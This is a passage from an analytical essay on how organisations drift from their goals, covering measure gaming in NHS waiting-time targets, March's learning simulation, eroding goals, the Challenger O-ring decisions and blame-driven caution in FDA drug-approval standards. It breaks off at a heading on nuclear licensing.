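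A measure can come apart from its goal in several ways, and most of them involve no cheating. Lalitha A R and Claude list four that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished in 2018, and a hospital's waiting times can illustrate each of them:

- **Regressional:** the measure matches the goal imperfectly, so the hospital with the shortest waits may just have had a quiet year.
- **Extremal:** the match fails at extreme values. Shortening a consultation from thirty minutes to twenty may free time for other patients, but shortening it to two would help nobody.
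- **Causal:** acting on the measure changes its relation to the goal. Short waits may be a sign of good management, but a hospital does not become well managed by rushing.
- **Adversarial:** someone exploits the gap, for example by entering a false time.

Strathern's wording is too strong if taken literally. When people are under pressure to raise a measure, it usually loses some of its value, and how much depends on what they could do to raise it without improving the thing it measures.

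### The multitask model

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled an agent with several tasks, only some of which the principal, such as an employer, can measure. For example, a teacher might spend *t₁* hours a week preparing pupils for a test and *t₂* hours on things the test leaves out. The school pays for test results, and for simplicity each hour of preparation earns the same bonus. The burden of the work on the teacher is ½(*t₁* + *t₂* − 10)². The value of the teaching to the school is √(*t₁t₂*), so the school needs some of both.

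With no bonus, the teacher works 10 hours, a workload that is no burden, and does not mind how the hours are divided. If the school asks for five hours on each task, the teacher agrees, and the value is √25, or 5.

Now suppose the school pays a bonus of 2 for each hour of test preparation. The teacher adds hours until the effort of another hour would offset the bonus, which happens at a total of 12. An hour on anything else is just as tiring and earns nothing, so all 12 hours go to test preparation. The school pays 24 in bonuses and the teacher works harder than before, but the value produced is √(12 × 0), or zero.

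The result is this stark because the formula makes the two tasks perfect substitutes. Only the total number of hours matters to the teacher, so even a bonus of one cent an hour would move all the teaching to the test. Real tasks are rarely so interchangeable. A teacher may get bored with drill, or may have set hours for other lessons. One can allow for this by writing the cost as ½*a*² + ½*b*² + *kab*, where *a* and *b* are the hours above or below five on each task. The number *k* gives the extent to which an hour on one task makes the other more tiring. Setting *k* to 1 gives the original formula, and setting it to 0 makes the tasks independent. The bonus of 2 then has these effects:

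| *k* | Hours on the test | Hours on the rest | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 5 | 5.9 |
| 0.5 | 7.7 | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| 0.8 | 10.6 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

In the first two rows, the bonus makes teaching worth more to the school, even where the untested work loses time, though the gain may not justify the teacher's extra effort. The zero in the last row also depends on assuming that test preparation is worthless without the rest. So the model predicts that targets do harm when the unmeasured work is important and people can easily take time from it, not in every case. Bevan and Hood read the model as showing that neither a few good signals nor many poor ones will prevent serious distortion.

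### Waiting times in English hospitals

The English National Health Service (NHS) is the best-measured case. From 2001 the government published a rating of zero to three stars for every NHS trust, the local body that runs hospitals, ambulances or other services. Trusts that missed a few key targets risked getting zero stars, and their chief executives risked losing their jobs. Successful trusts earned more freedom from inspection. Bevan and Hood called the regime "targets and terror" and compared it with Soviet planning.

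Reported performance improved enormously. The figures below come from Bevan and Hood's *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (2006).

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients spending over four hours in accident and emergency (A&E) | 23% (2002) | 5.3% (April–June 2004) |
| Patients waiting over 12 months for a planned admission | 67,000 (March 1998) | 24 (March 2005) |
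| Ambulance trusts reaching 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes | 1 of 17 (1999–2000) | 14 of 17 (2004–05) |

Some of the improvement was false. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" their response times, and in some records an unusually large number of calls had a response time of exactly eight minutes. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside A&E until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. Others put trolleys in hallways and classed them as "beds". According to official figures for 2004–05, 96% of A&E patients left within four hours, but only 77% of patients in an independent survey said they had.

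The worst case was in Bristol, where an eye service met its target for new outpatients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. In the terms of the multitask model, new and follow-up appointments were close to perfect substitutes, because the same doctors in the same clinic could see either kind of patient.

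Bevan and Hood could not tell how much of the overall improvement was genuine, because nobody had audited the figures systematically. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) later compared how waiting times changed in England and Scotland between 1997 and 2004 to estimate the policy's effect. Scotland had shared England's health policy until 1999 and did not adopt the regime. The policy cut the average wait for planned treatment by 13 days and the wait at the 90th percentile by 55 days, although the shortest waits grew by about a day. Planned admissions rose by 11%.

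They found no sign that this had made care worse, or that hospitals had delayed urgent patients to make room for people close to the limit. Deaths within 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points relative to Scotland, against an average of 1.7%. They did find some manipulation. For each extra percentage point of patients in danger of passing the limit, a hospital admitted just under 1% more people, but also suspended 2% more from the list and removed 2.7% more from it altogether. The researchers point out that their quality measures cover only people who got treatment, so they would miss any harm to patients wrongly removed from the list.

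The four-hour target in A&E shows that a real gain can look like gaming. More than a tenth of patients left A&E in the last ten minutes before the limit, and hospitals apparently admitted some people with minor problems just to avoid exceeding it. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, estimated how long patients would have stayed without the target and concluded that it saved those affected 21 minutes each. IFS's *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* (2020), an account of an earlier version of the research, reports that the target increased hospital admissions by 12% and costs by 5%. It also reports that the share of affected patients who died within a year fell from 9% to 8.7%, or about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13. The extra admissions made no difference to deaths. The researchers attribute the fall to shorter waits, since deaths fell most where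 waits fell most and among patients with urgent conditions such as sepsis and stroke.

A later target, which requires hospitals to see 92% of people within 18 weeks of referral, seems to have been less fair between patients. Medical Xpress (2023) reports a study that found trusts may be choosing patients by the target instead of by clinical need, because they gain nothing from treating people who have only just joined the list or have already waited longer than 18 weeks. Under the earlier target, nobody was supposed to wait longer than the maximum, so a patient over the limit still counted against the hospital. That may be why Propper and colleagues found no reordering.

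### The waiting list in 2025 and 2026

Hospitals have not met the 18-week target for about a decade, but the waiting list has recently begun to shrink. Watson and Fisher (2025), in *Why is the planned care waiting list coming down*, checked the official figures. Each month's list should equal the previous month's list plus new referrals minus completed cases, but the published list was consistently shorter. In the two years to March 2025, an average of about 245,000 cases a month, or 3% of the list, left the list without anyone reporting them as complete. In May 2025 hospitals completed only 86 cases for every 100 new referrals, yet the list shrank by about 30,000.

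Many of these "unreported removals" are legitimate. Some patients had already received treatment that nobody recorded, missed a first appointment, or appeared on the list twice. However, the government was also paying for removals. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Repeated parliamentary attempts to obtain information on NHS waiting-list validation and removals* (2026) includes ministers' answers on the subject, which the Conservative health spokesman collected and sent to the regulator. During drives to clean up the lists, trusts received £33 for each wait they ended above an agreed baseline. NHS England spent £32.5 million on these drives in 2025–26, enough for nearly a million waits at that rate. The health department holds no central count of the cases that trusts removed in this way.

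The government denies massaging the figures. In Healthcare Management's *Government denies massaging NHS waiting lists*, the department points out that unreported removals made up about 19–20% of all removals before the pandemic, compared with 14.4% in November 2025. Hospitals are also treating more people. They completed a record 18.6 million cases in 2025–26, alongside 3.18 million unreported removals, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2026). But the NHS had an interim goal of getting 65% of waits under 18 weeks by March 2026, and experts in HSJ's *Elective target hit after spike in 'unreported removals'* attributed most of that month's improvement to a record number of such removals. Kirby (2026) reports in *NHS likely to fall 'a long way short' of waiting times target* that the share of waits under 18 weeks was still only around 65% in October.

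Hospitals can shorten a waiting list by removing patients who no longer need treatment, which makes the list more accurate, or by removing patients who still need it, which improves only the number. The published data do not separate these two kinds of removal, so they do not show whether gaming is widespread. The Office for Statistics Regulation said that the statistics still met its code of practice, but that NHS England should explain removals more clearly.

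### When the number decides who survives

A teacher who drills pupils to earn a bonus distorts the work, but the school would carry on without the bonus. By contrast, when a budget, a manager's job or an organisation's right to exist depends on a measured result, people who protect that result also protect the organisation, even if they are thinking only of this month's figures. This is a concrete case of the incentive claim, and it doesn't require anyone to want to put survival first.

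The consequences attached to a measure seem to matter more than the measure itself. Wales also had a target of reaching 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes but no star ratings, and its ambulance service stayed at about 50% from 2001 to 2004. *Naming & Shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) used the same contrast between England and Wales to study hospital waiting lists. The two countries had similar policies and resources before 2001, and afterwards the main difference was what happened to hospitals that failed. Propper and colleagues cite an earlier version of that work as also finding that targets shortened waits in England.

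Fear of losing their job can lead a chief executive to treat more patients, which also serves the organisation's purpose. Keeping the job conflicts with that purpose when it is easier to improve the measured figure in a way that doesn't help patients. This happened in Bristol, where keeping the follow-up appointments would have protected people's sight but put the target at risk. The Bristol case comes close to meeting the conflict test, but would meet it fully only if the managers could see what the delays would do to patients.

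Conflicts of this kind are hard to correct when the people who check the number also depend on it. Bevan and Hood note that Soviet supervisors answered for the same output figures as the factories below them, so they deliberately ignored false reports and sometimes encouraged them. Factory directors also held back good results because a large surplus would have raised the next year's target. In Britain, those who set the target have sometimes gamed it too. The Institute for Government found that ministers reached their goal of 100,000 coronavirus tests a day by April 2020 only by encouraging tests for low-priority cases and reclassifying what counted as a test. When everyone from the ward to the minister needs the same number to rise, they share a bias, so losses at each level add up instead of cancelling out.

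The gaming counts as goal drift only if it grew over time. Bevan and Hood think it did, because honest managers saw that honesty put them at a disadvantage and began to copy those who gamed the measures. The studies they cite found gaming in between 7% and 33% of the organisations examined, but without regular audits nobody can say whether the share was rising. Spot checks at 55 trusts also found that reporting errors were not large enough to undermine the national trends.

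### What rules protect

Rules serve purposes that critics of bureaucracy tend to leave out. Merton himself observes that they protect junior staff from arbitrary superiors, because the same rules bind both. He also finds officials' resentment of favouritism useful, since it helps keep personal connections out of public decisions. Percival adds that citizens benefit from consistency, because a Canadian in Fredericton can expect the same treatment as one in Victoria, and this helps institutions earn trust.

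If equal treatment is one of the purposes of a naturalisation bureau, the officials who refused Balchen may have put that purpose above another rather than mistaken a means for an end. A clerk who could waive the residence rule for a famous pilot could also waive it for a friend, or find reasons to turn down an unpopular applicant who had met it. A strict rule can harm an identifiable person with a sympathetic story, but it also spares thousands of others from having to plead their case. This defence is weaker where nobody has the authority to make an exception or change the rule, because officials will then keep applying it to cases it obviously doesn't fit. Percival recommends a documented process for granting exceptions, and treating repeated exceptions as a sign that the rule needs to change.

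Published targets have a similar defence. They tell patients what to expect, and they give managers a stated priority instead of conflicting, half-stated ones that they cannot all meet. Bevan and Hood described extensive gaming but still thought that nobody would want to return to the waiting times of the 1990s. But this defence applies only when people meet the targets honestly. An ambulance trust that records a nine-minute response as eight minutes has not treated anyone more equally, and patients who rely on its figures will expect an ambulance sooner than it comes.

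## Efficiency and learning: how adaptation narrows and lowers the goal

An organisation can drift even when its figures are accurate and everyone follows the rules, because the people in it learn from results. They do more of what has worked and spend less time looking for something better. If results fall short for long enough, they start to expect less. Each adjustment may be reasonable at the time, but together they can leave the organisation doing a narrower or worse job than its founders intended.

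### Why refinement beats search

March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, distinguished exploration, the search for new possibilities, from exploitation, the refinement of known ones. An organisation needs both, and they compete for the same money and staff. A firm that improves a product it already sells can usually see the result within months. Basic research may pay off in ten years, or never, or mainly for other firms. Managers who allocate money based on the results they see will therefore tend to move it from research to product improvement, even if the research is worth more on average.

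Practice strengthens this tendency. Suppose a familiar method yields 60, while a new one would eventually yield 100 but yields only 40 while people are learning it. Anyone who tries each method once will go back to the familiar one, and every further use makes them better at it. March points out that people can become so good at an inferior method that they never practice a superior one enough to find out how good it is.

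### March's simulation

March used a simulation to show how this affects what an organisation knows. The simulated world has 30 features, each of which is either 1 or −1. Fifty people each hold a belief about every feature (1, −1, or 0 for no opinion), and at the start they are only guessing. The organisation also has a code, meaning the beliefs built into its rules and training, which starts with no opinion on anything. Two things happen in each period:

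1. Where the code has an opinion and a person disagrees, the person adopts the code's opinion with probability *p₁*.
2. The code changes to match the people who are right about more features than it is. If those who disagree with it on a feature outnumber those who agree by *k*, it keeps its opinion with probability (1 − *p₂*)*ᵏ* and otherwise switches to theirs. With *p₂* at 0.5 and a majority of three, it switches 87.5% of the time.

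In March's simulation, fifty people and their organisation's code, its set of shared beliefs, learn from each other until they all hold the same beliefs, right or wrong, and learning stops. March ran the simulation 80 times for each setting and found that organisations whose members learned quickly from the code ended up knowing less. Organisations did best by far when members learned slowly and the code changed fast.

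The code can improve only by learning from people who disagree with it. Suppose it is wrong about one feature, eight of the better-informed people are right, and the code does not switch at once. If *p₁*, the chance that a person adopts the code's belief in a given period, is 0.9, on average fewer than one of the eight will still be right after one period. If *p₁* is 0.1, about seven will be, and the code has more chances to learn from them. Fast learners gain at first, since the code is more accurate than the average person, but they also copy its mistakes.

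A mix of fast and slow learners did better than a group with the same average learning rate in which everyone learned at the same speed. The slow learners contributed most of the new knowledge and the fast learners got most of the benefit, so nobody had a selfish reason to learn slowly.

The damage was greatest when the world changed, which March simulated by giving each feature a 2% chance of flipping in each period. The code became more accurate for a while, then declined until it was no better than chance, because by then everyone agreed with it. Replacing a tenth of the members each period prevented this. The newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but some were right where the code was wrong. March warns that turnover helps much less if the organisation recruits people who already share its views.

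The simulation is about knowledge, and an organisation whose beliefs have stopped changing may be as devoted to its purpose as ever, but it will keep pursuing that purpose in a way that suited earlier conditions. The model also assumes that the code can identify the better-informed people, although nobody in it observes the world directly. An organisation that promoted people for agreeing with it would probably do worse. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, which builds on March's original simulation code, stresses a more hopeful result that readers often overlook: an organised group can learn in situations where its members could not learn alone.

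March's article also models competition, connecting learning with survival. Learning often makes results more reliable as well as better. Suppose ten equally good firms each have a 10% chance of coming first in a given year and a 10% chance of coming last. One firm refines its methods, which raises its average result by 0.3 standard deviations and halves the spread. If results follow a normal distribution, its chance of coming last falls to about 1%, but its chance of coming first also falls, to about 6%. This is an excellent trade if only the worst firm closes, but a poor one if the firm's purpose was to do something exceptional.

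### Quality standards and patents

Benner and Tushman (2002), in *Process management and technological innovation*, looked for this narrowing in the paint and photography industries from 1980 to 1999. They measured how much effort a firm put into making its processes consistent by counting its certificates under ISO 9000, a set of international quality standards. They then examined how far the firm's patents built on knowledge it had used in earlier patents. According to Knowledge at Wharton, they chose these industries because photography was in upheaval as digital technology replaced film, while paint makers were mainly trying to cut costs and reduce solvents.

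In both industries, firms with more certificates took out more patents that built on what they already knew, both in number and as a share of all their patents. Benner and Tushman concluded that exploitation "crowds out exploration".

A larger share of refinements does not in itself show that firms explored less. If a firm goes from 40 refinements to 60 and still makes 10 new departures, the share of refinements rises from 80% to 86% with no drop in exploration. The certificates were also not assigned at random, so a firm that had already decided to concentrate on its existing products might have sought certification for that reason. Patents also leave out any search that produced nothing to patent.

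The narrowing may also do little harm. Benner and Tushman later argued, in *Exploitation, exploration, and process management* (2003), that managing processes closely benefits organisations in stable conditions but is compatible only with small innovations. A paint maker may have lost little by refining its paint, while a maker of photographic film in the 1990s was refining a product that its customers were about to stop buying.

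### Goals that slide towards performance

How hard people search also depends on their target. As March notes, theories of limited rationality usually assume that people search when their best known option falls below the target and stop when it is above. Lowering the target can therefore end a search as effectively as finding a better option.

A floating goal is a target that people adjust towards recent performance. Barlas and Yasarcan, in *A Comprehensive Model of Goal Dynamics in Organizations*, trace the idea to writers such as John Sterman and Peter Senge, who work in system dynamics, the simulation of feedback in organisations. Senge's name for the downward case is "eroding goals". In the simplest version, *G* is the goal, *P* is performance, and time is in years:

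- d*G*/d*t* = (*P* − *G*)/*a*
- d*P*/d*t* = (*G* − *P*)/*b*

People lower the goal more slowly when *a* is larger, and improve performance more slowly when *b* is larger. Suppose the goal and performance both start at 100, and a shock takes performance down to 80. If *a* is 2 and *b* is 4, the goal moves twice as fast as performance. The goal falls by two-thirds of the 20-point gap, performance rises by the other third, and they meet at about 86.7.

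| Years after the shock | Floating goal | Performance with a floating goal | Performance with the goal fixed at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| 1 | 93.0 | 83.5 | 84.4 |
| 2 | 89.6 | 85.2 | 87.9 |
| 4 | 87.3 | 86.3 | 92.6 |
| 8 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 97.3 |

After one year, performance is almost the same under either goal, so someone looking only at results would hardly notice the difference. With a fixed goal, performance eventually returns to 100. With a floating goal, each further 20-point shock leaves both the goal and performance another 13.3 points lower, and after three shocks both are at 60 without anyone having chosen that level.

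People are often quicker to lower a goal than to raise performance. The Systems Thinker's *Drifting Goals* explains that a lower goal closes the gap at once, while corrective action usually takes time. But in the equations, the goal can also rise. An unusually good year that lifted performance by 20 points would leave the goal 13.3 points higher. If good and bad shocks were equally common and equally large, the goal would fluctuate without tending to fall. It erodes only if bad shocks outweigh good ones or people lower their goals more readily than they raise them.

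A fixed official target offers some protection. In one of Barlas and Yasarcan's simulations, people aim for a weighted average of the official target and their own past performance, and performance falls at first but then recovers fully. Any weight on the official target produces this recovery, but it can be extremely slow. If the goal in the two equations moves towards this kind of average, half the remaining shortfall disappears about every seven years when the official target has a weight of 50%, and about every 41 years when it has a weight of 10%.

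Barlas and Yasarcan consider even this too optimistic, because the simulation has no deadlines. People who decide that a target is impossible may keep lowering their own goals, whatever their managers announce. All these results depend on assumed rates of adjustment, so they show how goals can erode, but not how often they do.

### Work that moves towards the limit of safety

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described a similar slide in dangerous work in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). In his model, work has three limits. Beyond the first, the firm goes out of business; beyond the second, staff have more work than they will accept; and beyond the third, the work is no longer safe. Managers press for lower costs and staff look for easier ways to do the job, and both pressures push the work towards the limit of safety. Nobody needs to plan this, because staff vary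 their methods from day to day to suit conditions and so discover which shortcuts save time or effort.

Staff often cannot tell how near the limit is, because dangerous systems usually have several layers of protection. Suppose three independent safeguards each miss one hazard in a hundred, so that together they miss one in a million. If staff let two of them lapse, the third still stops 99 hazards out of 100. A hazard is then ten thousand times more likely to get through, but the staff may see nothing go wrong for years.

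Rasmussen's example is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. He traces the accident to decisions about the ship's equipment, passenger numbers, berths, schedule and docking procedure. People in different departments were each trying to save money, and none of them could see how their choices combined. Rasmussen argues that if one mistake had not set off the accident, another probably would have later.

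He finds the same pattern in court reports on other disasters, including Bhopal and Chernobyl. But someone who studies only disasters cannot tell how many organisations came equally close to the limit and then moved back. Measuring an organisation's approach to the limit is also difficult. Krasnovsky (2026) applies the theory to software in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen* and explains that many useful signals are shares of a total. If engineers spend a larger share of their time on new features, the share they spend on maintenance must fall, whether this is a safe trade-off or a growing risk.

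In Rasmussen's account, efficiency and stability are opposing pressures. Each saving uses up some of the margin that protects the organisation as well as the public, so a firm that becomes steadily more efficient may also become more likely to fail. (Excess caution can damage a purpose as well, but by a different route.)

### The space shuttle Challenger

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped from a joint in one of its booster rockets, where two rubber O-rings should have formed a seal. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported that neither NASA nor Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the rings.

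On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, gas eroded one of the O-rings sealing the booster joints by 0.053 inches. NASA kept flying the shuttle without redesigning the joint, while engineers worked out how much damage a ring could take. By March 1984 they had calculated that erosion would reach at most 0.090 inches, and a ring missing 0.095 inches had still sealed in a laboratory test. NASA approved the next flight on this margin of about 5%. A later test raised the tolerable damage to 0.125 inches. A member of the commission that investigated the Challenger accident suggested to Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster manager, that the criteria for flight had gone up as the damage went up, and Mulloy agreed.

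A safety check seems to have made the damage more common. Before each launch, technicians tested the seals by forcing air into the joints between the rockets' segments. The commission concluded that this air blew holes in the protective putty, which let jets of hot gas reach the rings. Only one of the first nine flights showed a problem in the joints, but over half of the flights did after NASA raised the test pressure to 200 pounds per square inch.

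The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this gradual acceptance of damage the "normalization of deviance". Her 1996 book on the launch decision made the term popular, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. In *System Effects*, a later comparison of NASA's two shuttle disasters, Vaughan emphasises that the decisions made sense to people at the time. Engineers often saw little or no damage on the flight after a damaged one, which persuaded them that they had fixed the problem. Once damage became frequent, they took it as a sign that the joint was behaving as predicted. Senior reviewers had to rely on the engineers' own analyses, and staff who had followed every rule believed they had done all they could for safety.

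NASA was under pressure to keep to the launch schedule partly because doing so helped it secure annual funding from Congress. But it stopped flying when it recognised a serious danger, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine. Most managers did not think the O-rings forced them to choose between the schedule and the crew's safety, so the case does not meet the conflict test. It is good evidence that a standard eroded, but weaker evidence that managers knowingly put the shuttle programme's survival first.

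Some engineers saw the danger. A NASA memo of January 1978 called a proper seal "mandatory to prevent hot gas leaks and resulting catastrophic failure". In December 1985, Thiokol asked NASA to mark the O-ring problem as closed in its tracking system, although the joint had not been fixed. When the commission asked the engineer Brian Russell why he had requested this, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before the launch, the system listed the problem as closed, which Mulloy later called an error.

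The night before the launch, managers also drew the wrong lesson from earlier flights. They compared the temperatures of flights with ring damage and saw no pattern, but they had left out the flights without damage. All four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F or below had damaged rings, compared with three incidents in twenty flights at 66°F or above. The joint temperature at Challenger's launch was 31°F.

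In 2003, NASA lost the shuttle Columbia after foam from its fuel tank struck the wing. Foam had been coming off the tank for years, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) compares the engineers' record of past flights to an "elastic waistband" that stretched to take in each larger deviation. Vaughan largely wrote the chapter containing this comparison, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, so it is not fully independent support for her theory. The reforms that followed Challenger had also weakened. The Challenger commission had asked for a safety office with direct authority over safety work throughout NASA, but safety staff at each centre still depended on the activities they were supposed to check for their funding.

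### Telling revision from erosion

Lowering a goal is sometimes the right decision. The Systems Thinker (1999) points out that an initial goal can be misdirected or circumstances may call for flexibility, though it warns that people under daily pressure can talk themselves into believing this. If an organisation has only enough staff to reach 90, a target of 100 achieves little. Some people will stop trying and others may falsify their figures. Managers who miss the target every year will also find it harder to notice new problems.

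An investigator who sees a goal fall after performance has fallen cannot tell whether managers adjusted it sensibly or let it float. Their response to a temporary setback is more informative. Suppose a flood closes half a hospital's operating theatres for six months. Sensible managers might lower that year's target, but they would restore it once the theatres reopened. If the goal floats, the target will stay low because people will have grown used to doing fewer operations. A permanent closure would not help the investigator, since both kinds of managers would end up with a lower target.

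If there has been no temporary setback, the recorded reasons for the change can help show whether a standard has eroded or been soundly revised. People whose standards are eroding argue from performance itself, for example that earlier flights had the same damage and came back safely. A sound revision needs other evidence about what is possible or what the purpose requires. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, by the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Challenger commission, describes an example of erosion. NASA originally seems to have followed a rule used by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator. Two sample engines had to run without failure for twice the time allowed in service, and a cracked turbine blade counted as a failure. When blades cracked in tests, NASA set the limit for some of them at 1,375 seconds, the running time at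 which the earliest crack had appeared, which left no margin. Some later tests found cracks at 1,150 seconds. NASA officials then argued that a blade had not failed until it broke.

The FAA was considering a similar relaxation for aircraft engines, because a crack takes time to grow into a break. Unlike NASA, it would allow this only after careful analysis with known models, for thoroughly tested materials and within a known range of experience. Feynman wrote that the shuttle's engine met none of these conditions.

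By this standard, the O-rings are a mixed case. Engineers tested how much damage a ring could take, which is a legitimate reason for revising a limit. However, they never understood why some flights damaged the rings and others did not, so they could infer little about the next flight from the worst damage so far. Officials claimed a safety factor of three because erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a ring would fail. Feynman compared this to finding a crack a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge. He argued that a beam designed not to crack has no safety factor once it cracks.

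It is still harder to tell whether the English health service's interim goal for waiting times is a sensible revision or erosion. Stating the lower figure openly while keeping the full target is consistent with a sensible revision. It would start to look like erosion if hospitals became able to do better and the interim goal did not rise.

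## Risk minimisation: how avoiding loss and blame crowds out the purpose

NASA let a safety limit loosen, but officials can also damage a purpose by being too cautious, and they often have good reason to be so cautious. If a regulator approves a dangerous drug, the victims can be identified, and reporters can find out who signed the approval. If the regulator refuses a drug that would have worked, patients keep dying of the disease as before, but nobody can tell which of them the drug would have saved, so nobody blames the official.

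### When to say yes

A simple rule shows how this imbalance affects decisions. Let *p* be the chance that a proposal turns out well, *B* the benefit if it does, and *H* the harm if it does not. Refusing the proposal leaves things as they are, which counts as zero. Approving it is better on average if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, which is the same as:

*p* > *H*/(*H* + *B*)

If a wrong approval does as much harm as a right one does good, an official should approve anything with more than a 0.5 chance of being right. But an official who expects blame for the harm and little credit for the benefit may weigh the harm nine times as heavily as the benefit. The required chance then rises to 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9.

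Suppose 100 proposals arrive with chances of success spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each would do either one unit of good or one unit of harm. On average, the two bars give these results:

| | Bar at 0.5 | Bar at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals approved | 50 | 10 |
| Harmful proposals approved | 12.5 | 0.5 |
| Good proposals refused | 12.5 | 40.5 |
| Good done minus harm done | 25 | 9 |

Under the higher bar, the public loses 16 of the 25 units of benefit it could have had. But a reporter who counted only harmful approvals would think the official had become much better at the job.

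An official can set a high bar without being timid. If a mistake would do nine times as much harm as a success would do good, the right bar is 0.9. To show that fear of blame has distorted a decision, an investigator therefore needs estimates of *H* and *B* that do not come from the official's own behaviour. The rule also leaves out a common third option, asking for more evidence. More evidence makes mistakes less likely, but people suffer losses while they wait for it, and those losses are as hard to trace as the losses from a refusal.

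The imbalance can also shrink. In October 1988, AIDS activists besieged the headquarters of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to demand faster access to experimental drugs. Officials facing that crowd could expect blame for refusing a drug as well as for approving one.

### Blame and reputation

The political scientist Christopher Hood, who also co-wrote the work on English hospital targets, studied such behaviour in *The Blame Game* (2011). He describes officials who avoid blame by managing how events look, handing risky decisions to someone else, or choosing policies that leave little to blame them for. A town council that closes a playground, for example, will never face a claim for a broken arm there, and no parent will sue it over the exercise local children miss. Fear of blame also gives principals a reason to delegate that is unrelated to the delegate's expertise. Hood accepts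 that this fear can do good, since it makes officials take care.

Michael Power, who studies accounting and auditing, argued in *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004) that organisations responsible for managing risks to the people they serve had become increasingly preoccupied with risks to their own reputations. Professionals respond by giving guarded opinions that they can defend later. A social worker who spends the afternoon documenting why a decision was reasonable has less time to visit the child it concerns.

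Both accounts support the claim about incentives and survival, because officials can behave in these ways without wanting to put their organisation first. Neither account includes an estimate of what the public loses. Company managers who take fewer risks than their shareholders would like may be responding to a similar incentive.

### Drug approval

In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) compared the usual statistical standard for new drugs with the one that would do patients the least harm overall. Under the usual standard, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing its trial. They calculated that the chance should be between 23.9% and 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, because patients have so little to lose, and between 1.2% and 1.5% for prostate cancer. The usual standard was therefore far too strict for some deadly diseases and somewhat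 too lenient for some milder ones.

Their method in effect puts medical data into the rule above. In the working version of the same paper, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) measured both kinds of error from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). They set *H* to 0.07, the severity of the harm that medical treatment causes in the United States. For *B* they used the severity of the disease, which they calculated by adding its deaths to the years people lived with disability because of it, then dividing by the number of people who had the disease or died of it.

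| Disease | Severity (*B*) | Bar for *p* | Best chance of passing for a useless drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 9% | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 13% | 16.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 28% | 5.1% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 37% | 3.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 58% | 1.2% |

On these figures, a drug for pancreatic cancer is worth approving if it has a 9% chance of working. Montazerhodjat and Lo found that the best standard was looser than 2.5% for 20 of the 25 leading causes of death they looked at. The exceptions were prostate cancer, breast cancer, diabetes, chronic kidney disease and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

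The last two columns measure different things. The bar applies to the chance that a drug works, given its trial results, while the 2.5% standard is the chance that a drug passes, given that it does not work. Converting one into the other requires assuming what share of the drugs that reach a trial work, and Montazerhodjat and Lo assumed half. On their assumptions, if a conventional trial has 1,345 patients in each group and a 90% chance of detecting a drug that works, a drug that only just passes has about a 75% chance of working. A 75% bar is right if a wrong approval does three times as much harm as a right one does good. For pancreatic cancer, the harm is only about a tenth of the benefit, according to their data.

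The finding that the standard is too lenient is less secure than the finding that it is too strict, because it depends on the size of the trial. Montazerhodjat and Lo also let the trial size vary, and their best trial for prostate cancer has 2,414 patients in each group. With only 1,345 in each group, weighing the same harms would give a best standard of about 4%, and the usual 2.5% would be slightly too strict even for prostate cancer.

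The estimates also assume that every drug has the same side effects, and that the share of candidates that work would stay at half if the standard changed. But if more than a quarter of useless drugs could pass, companies would have a reason to test more of them.

This evidence does not show that the FDA puts its own safety before patients' lives. Fear of blame might explain a strict standard for pancreatic cancer, but not why the same standard applies to much milder diseases. Montazerhodjat and Lo say that researchers borrowed the conventional figures from other industries, chiefly manufacturing, where rejecting a good product does much less harm than withholding a good drug. The evidence fits a rule that people have stopped connecting with its purpose, as in Merton's essay, at least as well as it fits self-protection. To meet the conflict test, an investigator would need records of officials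 refusing drugs to avoid criticism even though they thought the drugs worth approving.

Protecting people from bad drugs is also part of the FDA's purpose. In 1960 a company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide in the United States. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, held up the application because the evidence of safety was inadequate, although the drug was already on sale in Europe and the company kept pressing her. Thalidomide turned out to cause severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. Kelsey's caution was also right by the rule above, since a sedative offers a modest benefit and the possible harm was enormous. Her example supports strict standards for sedatives but gives little support for applying the same standards to drugs for pancreatic cancer.

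In 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on Bayesian methods, which combine a trial's results with earlier evidence. *Bayesian Approaches in Drug Development*, a review of the draft, describes it as a landmark but calls for more detail on choosing doses. Bayesian methods can estimate *p* directly, but someone still has to decide how heavily to weigh harm against benefit.

### Nuclear licensing

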